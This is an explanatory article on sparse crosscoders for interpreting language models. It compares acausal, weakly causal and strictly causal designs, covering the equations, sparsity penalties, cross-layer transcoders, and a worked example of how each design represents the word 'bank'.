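# Acausal, weakly causal and strictly causal crosscoders: which layers a sparse dictionary reads and writes

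## What is a crosscoder, and what problem does it solve?

A crosscoder is a tool for interpreting the internal activity of a neural network, usually a large language model. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies how trained networks work by examining their parts. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't understand just by looking at them. A crosscoder represents the activations of several layers at once as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to something recognisable, such as the names of US states or words that express negative feeling.

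Earlier dictionaries of this kind mostly covered one layer at a time. In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues proposed the multi-layer version in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic. They called the note preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results from a lab meeting, less rigorous than their full papers.

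### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP processes each position separately, passing its vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons.

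Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use, layer $l$ makes two updates at each token position:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x_{\text{pre}}^{l} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_{\text{pre}}^{l};\ \text{preceding tokens})$$

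$$x_{\text{pre}}^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l})$$

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier sublayers have added, so whatever one sublayer writes stays in the stream until a later one cancels it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

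### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents or computes, such as that the text is in French or that the current word is a surname. Much interpretability research assumes that a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, with the feature's strength given by how far the activation vector extends along that direction. If all the directions had to be perpendicular, a space of $n$ dimensions could hold only $n$ features. In superposition, a model stores more than $n$ features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $n$. However, features stored this way interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too.

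A network can tolerate the interference that superposition causes when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Results from a toy network don't prove anything about large language models, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise. But superposition would explain why single neurons in language models so often respond to unrelated things, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) says the toy results prompted the efforts to undo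 superposition with dictionary learning.

The standard tool for that job is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes the activation vector $x$ of one layer, computes a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of $z$ corresponds to one latent, the basic unit of the dictionary. A latent's encoder weights determine when it becomes active, and its decoder vector is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt activation. If training goes well, a latent matches a feature, but training doesn't guarantee this. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

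A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target. It reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to trace how features before an MLP give rise to features after it. This is hard with SAEs because the connection between a latent before the MLP and one after it can run through too many neurons to examine. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, the connection runs through a few active latents instead. Transcoder latents seem about as interpretable as SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable.

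### Features that several layers build together

SAEs and transcoders of this kind take the layer as the natural unit of study. The Anthropic note's first argument against doing so starts from the arithmetic of the residual stream. Take two MLPs in a row and ignore the attention between them. If $x$ enters the first, the stream after the second is

$$x + \text{MLP}^{1}(x) + \text{MLP}^{2}\big(x + \text{MLP}^{1}(x)\big)$$

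The two MLPs are sequential only because the second one's input includes the first one's output. If the second MLP mostly responds to directions that the first has hardly changed, that output makes little difference, and the result is close to $x + \text{MLP}^{1}(x) + \text{MLP}^{2}(x)$, where both MLPs act in parallel on the same input. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe two layers as "almost parallel branches" with one extra connection, through which the earlier layer can influence the later one.

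Suppose the model has to compute a feature that takes a single step. A deep model has many more layers than it needs for this, so it could easily split the work between neurons in two consecutive layers, each supplying part of the same direction. This is cross-layer superposition, whereas in ordinary superposition the model spreads a feature over several neurons in one layer. A transcoder trained on either MLP alone would capture only that MLP's share of the feature. When a network has truly parallel branches, researchers already run dictionary learning on them jointly, and the note proposes doing the same for branches that are only nearly parallel.

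Experiments that rewire trained models give a rough idea of how parallel their layers are. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports that running layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model side by side raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3.1 points. Shuffling the order of layers 15 to 25 raised it by 2.9 points. Both changes made the model worse without breaking it. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) gave all the middle layers the same early input and averaged their outputs. Scores declined gently on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of math word problems, which is roughly what one would expect if multi-step reasoning needs the layers to run in order.

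These experiments make the premise plausible for the middle of a network, but they don't show whether any given feature is built jointly, and there is little direct evidence of that. Lindsey and colleagues found many latents whose decoder vectors grow gradually longer over a run of layers, which fits cross-layer superposition. They pointed out that the pattern would fit equally well if one layer produced the whole feature and the next merely amplified it. They thought circuit analysis, which traces a computation step by step, would be the best way to tell the two apart. Nearly two years later, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the evidence as consistent with both explanations. It found no published bound on how many features a model could store across layers in this way, although such bounds exist for a single layer.

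### Features that persist, and the count of 13

The second problem, duplicated features, does not depend on that conjecture. The residual stream keeps whatever later layers don't cancel, so a feature computed in layer 5 may still be present in layer 25. If a separate SAE is trained on each layer in between, each one will learn the feature again as a new latent with a new number. As some evidence of this duplication, *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier SAE studies that found features active in nearly the same direction across many consecutive layers.

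Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this duplication with a hypothetical case. Features 1 and 2 are present in the stream by some layer $L$. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them, for example by a logical "and", to form feature 3. All three features are still present in layer $L+4$. With one SAE per layer, features 1 and 2 each take up a latent in all five layers, and feature 3 takes up one in each of the last three, for a total of 13 latents.

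The duplicate latents also enlarge the causal graph. Each latent needs an arrow to its duplicate in the next layer, and these ten arrows show only that a feature persisted. Four more arrows show features 1 and 2 feeding feature 3, two for each of the layers that compute it. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, with arrows only from features 1 and 2 to feature 3, which is the interaction of interest in this example.

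Feature 3 also shows that both problems can occur in one feature. Two MLPs build it together, which is cross-layer superposition, and it then persists. The problems are still distinct, because a single layer may produce all of a persistent feature but never all of a jointly built one. Both require a latent that spans several layers, which a crosscoder provides.

A crosscoder groups duplicate latents during training. Lindsey and colleagues say that, in theory, one could instead train the 13 latents first and then merge the duplicates by grouping those that become active on the same tokens. They expected problems in practice, chiefly because SAE training is partly random, so two SAEs may split up the same features differently and their latents may not match one to one.

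### The equations of a basic crosscoder

Write $a^{l}(x)$ for the activation vector of layer $l$ on a token $x$, and let $l$ run over the chosen set of layers. The crosscoder has an encoder matrix for each layer. It adds up what they all produce, then applies the ReLU once:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,a^{l}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

The result is a single list of latent activations for the token, shared by every layer. Each layer then has its own decoder, which turns that one list into an estimate of the layer's activations:

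$$\hat{a}^{l}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

Each latent has one activation value per token and one decoder vector per layer. If a latent has the value 2 on some token, it adds twice its layer-1 vector to the estimate for layer 1, twice its layer-2 vector to the estimate for layer 2, and so on. Some of these vectors may be almost zero, in which case the latent adds almost nothing to the estimates for those layers.

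A latent's vectors can point in different directions in different layers. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all layers of the residual stream, but in that dictionary a feature counted as the same in two layers only if it had the same direction in both. In a crosscoder, a feature is identified across layers by the inputs that activate it, so its direction can change with depth. Although a crosscoder has encoder weights for every layer, Demou and colleagues found that the activations of standard crosscoder latents depend on only about two layers on average.

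Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l}\big\|a^{l}(x)-\hat{a}^{l}(x)\big\|^{2} + \lambda\sum_{i} z_i(x)\sum_{l}\big\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\big\|$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between true and estimated activations, summed over layers. Layers with large activations would otherwise dominate this sum, so Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations separately before training to give every layer a comparable weight.

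The second part is the sparsity penalty, in which $i$ numbers the latents and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The loss penalises the sizes of the activations as a substitute for the number of active latents, because a count changes in jumps and gives training no useful gradient. Each activation is multiplied by the length of its decoder vectors because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

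Lindsey and colleagues regard SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the crosscoder. An SAE is a crosscoder that reads and writes a single layer, and a transcoder is one that reads only an MLP's input and writes only that MLP's output.

A feature that persists through 18 layers adds 18 to the combined L0 of 18 separate SAEs but only 1 to the L0 of a crosscoder. Whether the lower L0 is a real gain depends on whether one wants a short description of the whole model or of each layer separately.

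### Two ways to weight the penalty

The penalty above adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, layer by layer. There is an alternative that looks more natural mathematically, which is to join all the decoder vectors of a latent end to end and take the length of the one long vector. The inner sum then becomes the root of the summed squares:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{l}\big\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\big\|^{2}}$$

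Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 in each of four layers. The dictionary can represent it with one shared latent, whose decoder vectors have length 1 in all four layers, or with four latents that write to one layer each. If the penalty is the sum of the decoder lengths, both solutions have a penalty of 4, and the shared latent's advantage is that it frees three latents to represent other features. If the penalty for each latent is instead the square root of the sum of squared lengths, the four separate latents still have a total penalty of 4, but the shared latent has a penalty of only 2, so the penalty itself favors sharing.

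The root of squares also adds very little penalty for a small decoder vector in an additional layer, so latents end up making small contributions to layers where they hardly matter. Suppose a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 in one layer, and training adds a vector of length 0.1 in a second. The sum of lengths rises by 0.1, while the root of squares rises by only about 0.005.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore prefer the sum of lengths both for comparing crosscoders with ordinary SAEs and for finding features that belong to only one layer. The sum gives a crosscoder the same penalty as a set of per-layer SAEs making the same contributions, so their losses can be compared directly. The joint length would make the crosscoder look better by giving it a smaller penalty. People also use crosscoders to compare two models, with the sums running over models instead of layers. Mishra-Sharma,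 Bricken and colleagues report the same pattern for this use in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, where only the sum of lengths yields latents exclusive to one model.

The root of squares gives better reconstruction per active latent when each latent is counted once for the whole model, so Lindsey and colleagues think it may be preferable for anyone who needs neither of those two things. They used the sum in every experiment in the note. Some later crosscoders replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active latents, which removes the need to choose. Demou and colleagues allow 64 per token on average, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the same kind of cap, called BatchTopK.

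In the form given here, which the note presents as only the basic version, every latent has an encoder and a decoder for every layer. Other crosscoders can restrict which layers a latent may read and which it must write by fixing any of the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}^{l}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{l}$ at zero for some of the latents. They can also read activations at one point in the network and predict those at another.

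## How do the acausal, weakly causal and strictly causal designs differ?

Two choices define the design of a crosscoder: which layers each latent reads and which layers it writes. A latent reads a layer if training may give it non-zero encoder weights there, and it writes a layer if training may give it a non-zero decoder vector there. Let $R_i$ be the set of layers that latent $i$ reads and $T_i$ the set it writes, with $T$ for target. The two sums of the basic crosscoder then become

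$$z_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l \in R_i} W_{\text{enc},i}^{l}\cdot a^{l} + b_{\text{enc},i}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l} = \sum_{i\,:\,l \in T_i} z_i\,W_{\text{dec},i}^{l} + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

The activation of latent $i$ depends only on the layers in $R_i$, and the estimate of layer $l$ uses only the latents that have $l$ in their target set. Lindsey and colleagues call crosscoders with these restrictions masked crosscoders.

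An acausal crosscoder puts every layer in both sets. In a weakly causal crosscoder, no latent writes a layer that comes before one it reads. In a strictly causal crosscoder, everything a latent writes comes later in the model's computation than everything it reads. If the sets list activations in the order in which the model computes them, the two causal conditions are

$$\text{weakly causal: } \max R_i \le \min T_i \qquad\qquad \text{strictly causal: } \max R_i < \min T_i$$

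"Causal" here refers only to the order of the layers, from the bottom of the network to the top. It doesn't mean that a latent causes anything in the model. It also has nothing to do with the order of words in the text, since a latent reads and writes at a single token position.

### The acausal crosscoder

In a model with four layers, all latents of an acausal crosscoder have the same read and write sets:

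| Latents | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |

An acausal crosscoder uses layer 4 to help determine the latent activations from which it rebuilds layer 1, although the model computes layer 1 first. This is fine for describing activations that already exist, but the crosscoder can't compute any latents until the model has run through all the layers.

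### The weakly causal crosscoder

The weakly causal condition allows many arrangements. A latent that reads layers 1 and 2 and writes layers 2, 3 and 4 satisfies it. The latent would violate the condition if it also wrote layer 1, because layer 2 would then help to rebuild an earlier layer.

Lindsey and colleagues concentrated on one simple member of this family. They assigned each latent a layer $i$. Its encoder reads layer $i$ alone, and its decoder tries to reconstruct layer $i$ and all later layers. With four layers, this gives four groups of latents:

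| Latents | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | read, write | write | write | write |
| Group 2 | – | read, write | write | write |
| Group 3 | – | – | read, write | write |
| Group 4 | – | – | – | read, write |

Write $z^{k}$ for the activations of the latents in group $k$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}$ for the decoder matrix that carries them to layer $l$. The sums become

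$$z^{k} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{k}\,a^{k} + b_{\text{enc}}^{k}\big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\,z^{k} + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

The estimate of layer 3, for instance, adds contributions from groups 1, 2 and 3. The estimate of layer 1 uses only group 1, so the first layer in effect has an ordinary SAE. Latents in group 4 read and write only layer 4, as SAE latents do, but the other three groups also contribute to the estimate of that layer.

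"Weakly causal" now usually means that the encoder reads a single layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries that Google released for its Gemma 3 language models, including crosscoders of this kind. The paper's stated reason for the restriction is to prevent latents from using information from future layers to encode past activations. Any design in the wider weakly causal family would prevent that, but reading one layer also gives each latent a definite place in the network.

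### The strictly causal crosscoder

The main strictly causal design is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. It distinguishes two kinds of activation in each layer. Its latents read the residual stream just before an MLP, written $x_{\text{mid}}^{l}$ in the notation introduced earlier, and predict MLP outputs, $y^{l} = \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l})$. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by these equations:

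$$z^{k} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{k}\,x_{\text{mid}}^{k}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\,z^{k}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The CLT has one group of latents for each MLP. The small model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 18 layers but no MLP in the first, so its CLT has 17 groups.

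The decoder sum has the same form as in the weakly causal crosscoder, and it includes the term $k = l$. A latent that reads layer 2 therefore writes to the MLP of layer 2 as well as to those of layers 3 and 4. It may seem odd to call this strictly causal when the latent writes to the layer it reads. The explanation is that a layer is not a single moment in the computation. The latent reads the stream before the MLP has run, and the MLP produces its output afterwards. Listing the activations of the four-layer model in the order of computation makes this visible:

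| Latents | $x_{\text{mid}}^{1}$ | $y^{1}$ | $x_{\text{mid}}^{2}$ | $y^{2}$ | $x_{\text{mid}}^{3}$ | $y^{3}$ | $x_{\text{mid}}^{4}$ | $y^{4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | read | write | – | write | – | write | – | write |
| Group 2 | – | – | read | write | – | write | – | write |
| Group 3 | – | – | – | – | read | write | – | write |
| Group 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | read | write |

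In every row, all the writes lie to the right of the read, so no cell contains both. In the weakly causal table, each group has one cell that does. A weakly causal latent in group 2 helps rebuild the vector it reads, but a CLT latent in group 2 has to help predict the MLP's output for that vector, so it can't succeed by copying its input.

The order also lets a researcher run a CLT alongside the model. The model produces everything that groups 1 to 3 read before MLP 3 runs, so the estimate $\hat{y}^{3}$ could replace MLP 3's real output.

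Language models usually normalise the stream (rescale it to a standard size) before passing it to the MLP, so a transcoder that reads the stream "before the MLP" could read it before or after this step. McDougall and colleagues specify that their transcoders read it just after. The choice affects what the encoder weights mean but not the causal class, since both points precede the MLP's output.

Ameisen and colleagues train the CLT with a loss that resembles the basic crosscoder's, with a different sparsity penalty:

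$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l}\big\|y^{l}-\hat{y}^{l}\big\|^{2} + \lambda \sum_{i}\tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,z_i\big)$$

$\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors, whereas the 2024 note adds up the vectors' lengths. For small inputs, tanh rises almost in proportion to its input, then it levels off at 1. An input of 3 gives 0.995, so doubling it adds almost nothing to the penalty. With a large enough constant $c$, each clearly active latent incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$, however strongly it is active and however many layers it writes to. The total penalty is then roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, with each latent counted once for the whole model.

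### When reads and writes differ from the table

A write set only specifies where a latent may write. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how much CLT latents write to later layers, using the fraction of a latent's decoder length that goes to layers after the one it reads. This fraction tends to be smaller for latents whose encoder direction closely matches a single neuron of the MLP in the layer they read, and the correlation was negative in every layer tested. Latents that closely match one neuron thus behave more like those of a per-layer transcoder.

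A latent can also depend on layers outside its read set. In the equations above, each latent becomes active or not according to its own threshold. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) instead pools the candidate activations of all $L$ layers and keeps only the $L \cdot k$ with the highest scores, so that the number of active latents can differ from layer to layer. With four layers and $k = 50$, the 200 highest-scoring latents stay active, and a latent in group 1 may drop out because latents in group 4 score higher. Its encoder weights still cover only layer 1, but its final activation depends on layers the model has yet to compute. While this selection rule applies, the activations violate the strictly causal condition even though the weights satisfy it.

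Some CLTs also have a route from input to output that bypasses the latents altogether. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs both with and without a skip connection, a learned matrix that maps each MLP's input directly to the estimate of its output:

$$\hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\,z^{k} + b_{\text{dec}}^{l} + W_{\text{skip}}^{l}\,x_{\text{mid}}^{l}$$

The skip connection's matrix is meant to absorb the linear part of what the MLP does, such as rotating a feature that is already present, so that the latents can represent what is new or nonlinear. It connects each MLP's input only to that same MLP's output, so the dictionary still carries all influence between layers through latents. The CLT remains strictly causal because the skip connection follows the order of computation.

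### SAEs and per-layer transcoders as special cases

Shrinking the write sets of a multi-layer dictionary can turn it into single-layer dictionaries. If every decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}$ with $k \neq l$ in the weakly causal crosscoder is set to zero, group 1 reads and writes only layer 1, group 2 only layer 2, and so on, which leaves four separate SAEs.

The same change turns a CLT into four per-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, defines both designs with the same encoder, so they differ only in the decoder. In a CLT, the estimate of an MLP's output may depend on latents from all layers "up to and including" the MLP's own (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026).

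An SAE is weakly causal because it writes the same activations that it reads, and a per-layer transcoder is strictly causal. An SAE also counts as a one-layer acausal crosscoder, since it reads and writes every layer it covers. The acausal and weakly causal designs differ only when a dictionary covers at least two layers.

Lindsey and colleagues also built a small hybrid of an SAE and a transcoder. Its latents read the residual stream before one MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. It is weakly causal under the definitions above because its targets include the activations it reads. It would be an ordinary transcoder if it reconstructed only the MLP's output, and an SAE if it reconstructed only the stream. Because the hybrid covers only one layer of the model, the definitions have to refer to the order of activations and not just to layer numbers.

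### Two further choices: target and span

A crosscoder's causal class and its target are separate choices, though reports often present them together, such as weakly causal crosscoders with the residual stream and strictly causal ones with MLP outputs. A strictly causal crosscoder could also use the residual stream alone, with a latent that reads layer 2 and writes only layers 3 and 4. The acausal crosscoders in *Interactions between crosscoder features* have more than one kind of target. They reconstruct activations at 17 points before and after the attention and MLP sublayers of a small model that writes children's stories.

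The meaning of a decoder vector depends on whether the dictionary reconstructs the residual stream or the MLP outputs. Suppose MLP 1 in a four-layer model adds a feature to the stream with strength 1 and no later sublayer alters it. The stream contains the feature after every layer, so a latent in a residual-stream crosscoder needs a decoder vector of length 1 for all four layers. Only MLP 1's output contains the feature, so a latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs a decoder vector only for that MLP. A long decoder vector for a late layer can therefore mean only that the feature persists from an earlier layer in a residual-stream crosscoder. In a CLT, it means that the late MLP itself adds something to the stream whenever the latent is active.

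The strictly causal design, as Lindsey and colleagues presented it, can't capture what attention computes, because a CLT latent reads only one token position and attention brings in information from others. They listed three ways around this. The first is to treat attention as a fixed linear operation, using the attention pattern the model produced on a given prompt. The second is to use a strictly causal crosscoder for MLP outputs and a weakly causal one, whose latents read the attention outputs themselves, for attention outputs. The third is to develop an interpretable replacement for the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues later took the first approach.

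A crosscoder of any causal class may cover every layer, a sliding window of layers or a chosen few. Lindsey and colleagues tried a windowed version, which they called "convolutional", in which each latent reads and writes only its own $K$ consecutive layers. A window of one layer gives per-layer SAEs, and a window as long as the model gives the full acausal crosscoder. At lengths in between, each latent is still acausal within its window. If it covers layers 2 and 3, for example, layer 3 helps to reconstruct layer 2.

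McDougall and colleagues trained their weakly causal crosscoders on four layers of each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. In the largest model these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. A latent that reads layer 31 writes layers 31, 40 and 53. The crosscoder neither reads nor reconstructs the layers in between. They trained CLTs on all layers, but only for the two smallest models.

Like a window, the random masking that Demou and colleagues use hides layers from the encoder, but it encourages latents to use more layers, whereas a window limits how many they may use. For each token, their method randomly selects which layers to hide, with a fixed probability for each layer, and still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct the hidden layers. A latent that relies on a single layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favors latents that draw on several. Masking does not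 change a latent's read and write sets.

### The same words in different senses

The three-way division comes from the 2024 note, where the strictly causal designs are once called "strongly causal". McDougall and colleagues use "weak causality" for the version in which each latent reads one layer, which is just one of the note's weakly causal architectures. They also list CLTs separately from crosscoders, whereas in the note they are strictly causal crosscoders.

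*Interactions between crosscoder features* divides crosscoders into two classes. Causal crosscoders predict later layers from earlier ones and generalise transcoders, while acausal crosscoders predict the same layers they take as input. A weakly causal latent rebuilds the layer it reads and also predicts the layers after it, so it doesn't fit clearly into either class.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), classifies crosscoders by the layers they read. A causal crosscoder reads only from layers $\ell' \le \ell$, and an acausal one reads from any layer. This works if $\ell$ is the layer being reconstructed, in which case the causal condition matches the weakly causal family. The layers a latent reads are not enough to classify it, because a latent that reads only layer 3 is not causal if it also writes layer 1. The survey has no separate class for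 strictly causal crosscoders and, like McDougall and colleagues, treats the CLT as a different kind of dictionary.

| Source | Reads all layers, writes all layers | Reads layer $i$, writes $i$ and later layers | Reads before MLP $i$, writes outputs of MLP $i$ and later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | acausal | weakly causal | strictly causal |
| McDougall and colleagues | crosscoder, with no special name | weakly causal | CLT, separate from crosscoders |
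| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | acausal | no clear place | causal |
| Barez and colleagues | acausal | causal | CLT, separate from crosscoders |

A finding about "causal crosscoders" may concern dictionaries that predict computation the model has not yet performed, or dictionaries that mostly reconstruct the residual stream activations they have just read. The only way to tell is to check which layers the dictionaries read and write.

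## What can each design represent, and what does it miss?

An idealized four-layer model illustrates the differences between the designs. We look at its residual stream after each layer, at the token "bank". The word contributes a vector $b$ of length 1, which stays in the stream throughout. The stream carries no information about which kind of bank it is until layer 3, where attention brings in information from earlier in the sentence. Attention adds a vector $r$ if the sentence is about a river, or $f$ if it is about money. Both $r$ and $f$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to $b$ and to each other. For now, the MLPs add nothing at this token.

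| Sentence | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | $b$ | $b$ | $b + r$ | $b + r$ |
| Money | $b$ | $b$ | $b + f$ | $b + f$ |

$b + r$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, by Pythagoras. Suppose each dictionary must reconstruct the stream exactly, biases are zero, and every active latent has activation 1.

### Two latents or three

An acausal crosscoder can represent both senses of "bank" with two latents, one for "river bank" and one for "finance bank". The "river bank" latent writes $b$ to layers 1 and 2 and $b + r$ to layers 3 and 4. Its encoder detects the sense in layer 3 or 4. Only one latent is active on each token.

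A weakly causal crosscoder can't represent each sense of "bank" with a single latent that writes to all four layers. The stream after layers 1 and 2 is identical in the two sentences, so a latent that distinguishes them has to read layer 3 or 4, and the weakly causal condition then prevents it from writing to layers 1 and 2. Allowing each latent to read several layers wouldn't help. The dictionary needs a "bank" latent for the early layers and one more latent for each sense, three in total, with two active on each token.

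The two active latents can divide the later layers in different ways. The "bank" latent can persist through all four layers while a separate latent adds $r$ in layers 3 and 4. Alternatively, the "bank" latent can stop after layer 2, and a "river bank" latent can write all of $b + r$ from layer 3 on. The table shows both versions, with per-layer SAEs for comparison. Its last two columns use the two sparsity penalties described earlier, which take either the sum of a latent's decoder lengths or the square root of the sum of their squares.

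| Dictionary | Latents | Active per token | Sum of lengths | Root of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAEs | 6 | 4 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| Acausal | 2 | 1 | 4.83 | 2.45 |
| Weakly causal, "bank" stops after layer 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.83 | 3.41 |
| Weakly causal, "bank" persists | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3.41 |

The acausal latent's decoder lengths are 1, 1, 1.41 and 1.41, which add up to 4.83. When the "bank" latent stops after layer 2, the same four lengths are split between two latents, so the total is unchanged. When it persists, its lengths add up to 4 and the sense latent adds another 2, for a total of 6. No dictionary can have a penalty below 4.83, because the vectors written to a layer have to add up to the stream there, and their total length can't be less than the length of their sum.

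The sum of lengths therefore doesn't penalize weak causality here, although weak causality requires an extra latent. But the sum does favor the less natural of the two weakly causal solutions, in which the "bank" latent stops contributing after layer 2 even though $b$ is still in the stream. That solution has a smaller sum only because it uses one vector of length 1.41 where the other uses two vectors of length 1.

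Under the root of squares, the acausal crosscoder has a lower penalty. Its one latent has a penalty of $\sqrt{1+1+2+2} = 2.45$, while each weakly causal solution has a penalty of $2 + \sqrt{2} = 3.41$. Training could reduce the 3.41 by blending the two weakly causal solutions. If each of the two active latents supplies half of $b$ in layers 3 and 4, the penalty falls to 3.16, and some messier blends lower it further. No blend reaches 2.45, because the two latents' full decoder vectors, joined across layers, would have to point in the same direction, which is impossible when one of them is zero in layers 1 and 2.

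McDougall and colleagues avoid both formulas by directly penalising the number of active latents to push it towards a target. The acausal crosscoder still scores best on this measure, with one active latent, but the two weakly causal solutions tie at two.

The example favors latents that combine a word with its sense, because $r$ occurs only with "bank". If attention added the same $r$ to ten different words in sentences about rivers, a dictionary of combined latents would need ten for the river sense alone, whereas a single latent for $r$ would cover all ten words. An acausal crosscoder could also learn that single latent, because it can use later layers when encoding earlier ones but doesn't have to.

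### Later layers as evidence about earlier ones

Nothing in layers 1 and 2 separates a river bank from a financial one. The acausal "river bank" latent still has decoder vectors of length 1 in those layers, so its decoder norm profile (the lengths of its decoder vectors, layer by layer) wrongly suggests that the model represents "river bank" from the start. The latent is active because of what the model computes later. Weak causality rules out this use of future layers in McDougall and colleagues' crosscoders.

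In an example this small, a researcher could see the problem in the decoder directions, because the "river bank" and "finance bank" latents write identical vectors to layers 1 and 2 but vectors 60 degrees apart to layers 3 and 4. In a real dictionary, the researcher would first have to know which latents to compare.

A change in the direction of a latent's decoder vector is less certain evidence. The "river bank" latent's decoder vector turns by 45 degrees between layers 2 and 3, from $b$ to $b + r$. Lindsey and colleagues found substantial drift in most latents of their acausal crosscoder, even across layers where the decoder norms stayed large. They inferred that the model does more than pass these features along unchanged. The "bank" example suggests that drift may also occur because one latent covers different content at different layers.

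Looking at what drives a latent is more direct. Demou and colleagues set the activations of one layer to zero at the crosscoder's input and measure how much each latent's activation changes. For latent $i$ and layer $l$, the average relative change is

$$S_i^{l} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ without layer } l)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They then divide the sum of these changes by the largest one:

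$$c_i = \frac{\sum_l S_i^{l}}{\max_l S_i^{l}}$$

They call this functional coherence. It is 1 if a latent depends on a single layer, and equals the number of layers if it depends on all of them equally. Replacing $S_i^{l}$ with decoder lengths gives a second score, norm coherence, which measures how evenly a latent writes across layers.

For the "river bank" latent, norm coherence is about 3.4 out of 4. Functional coherence is 1 if the encoder finds $r$ in layer 3 alone, and 2 if it relies equally on layers 3 and 4. Demou and colleagues found a similar gap in a real crosscoder covering eight layers of Pythia-410M, where norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2.

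That gap doesn't prove that the latents use later layers to encode earlier ones. A latent that reads only the first layer and writes evenly to all eight would have the same kind of scores, and it would satisfy the weakly causal condition. Telling the cases apart requires knowing which layers have the large $S_i^{l}$ values, which the coherence score discards.

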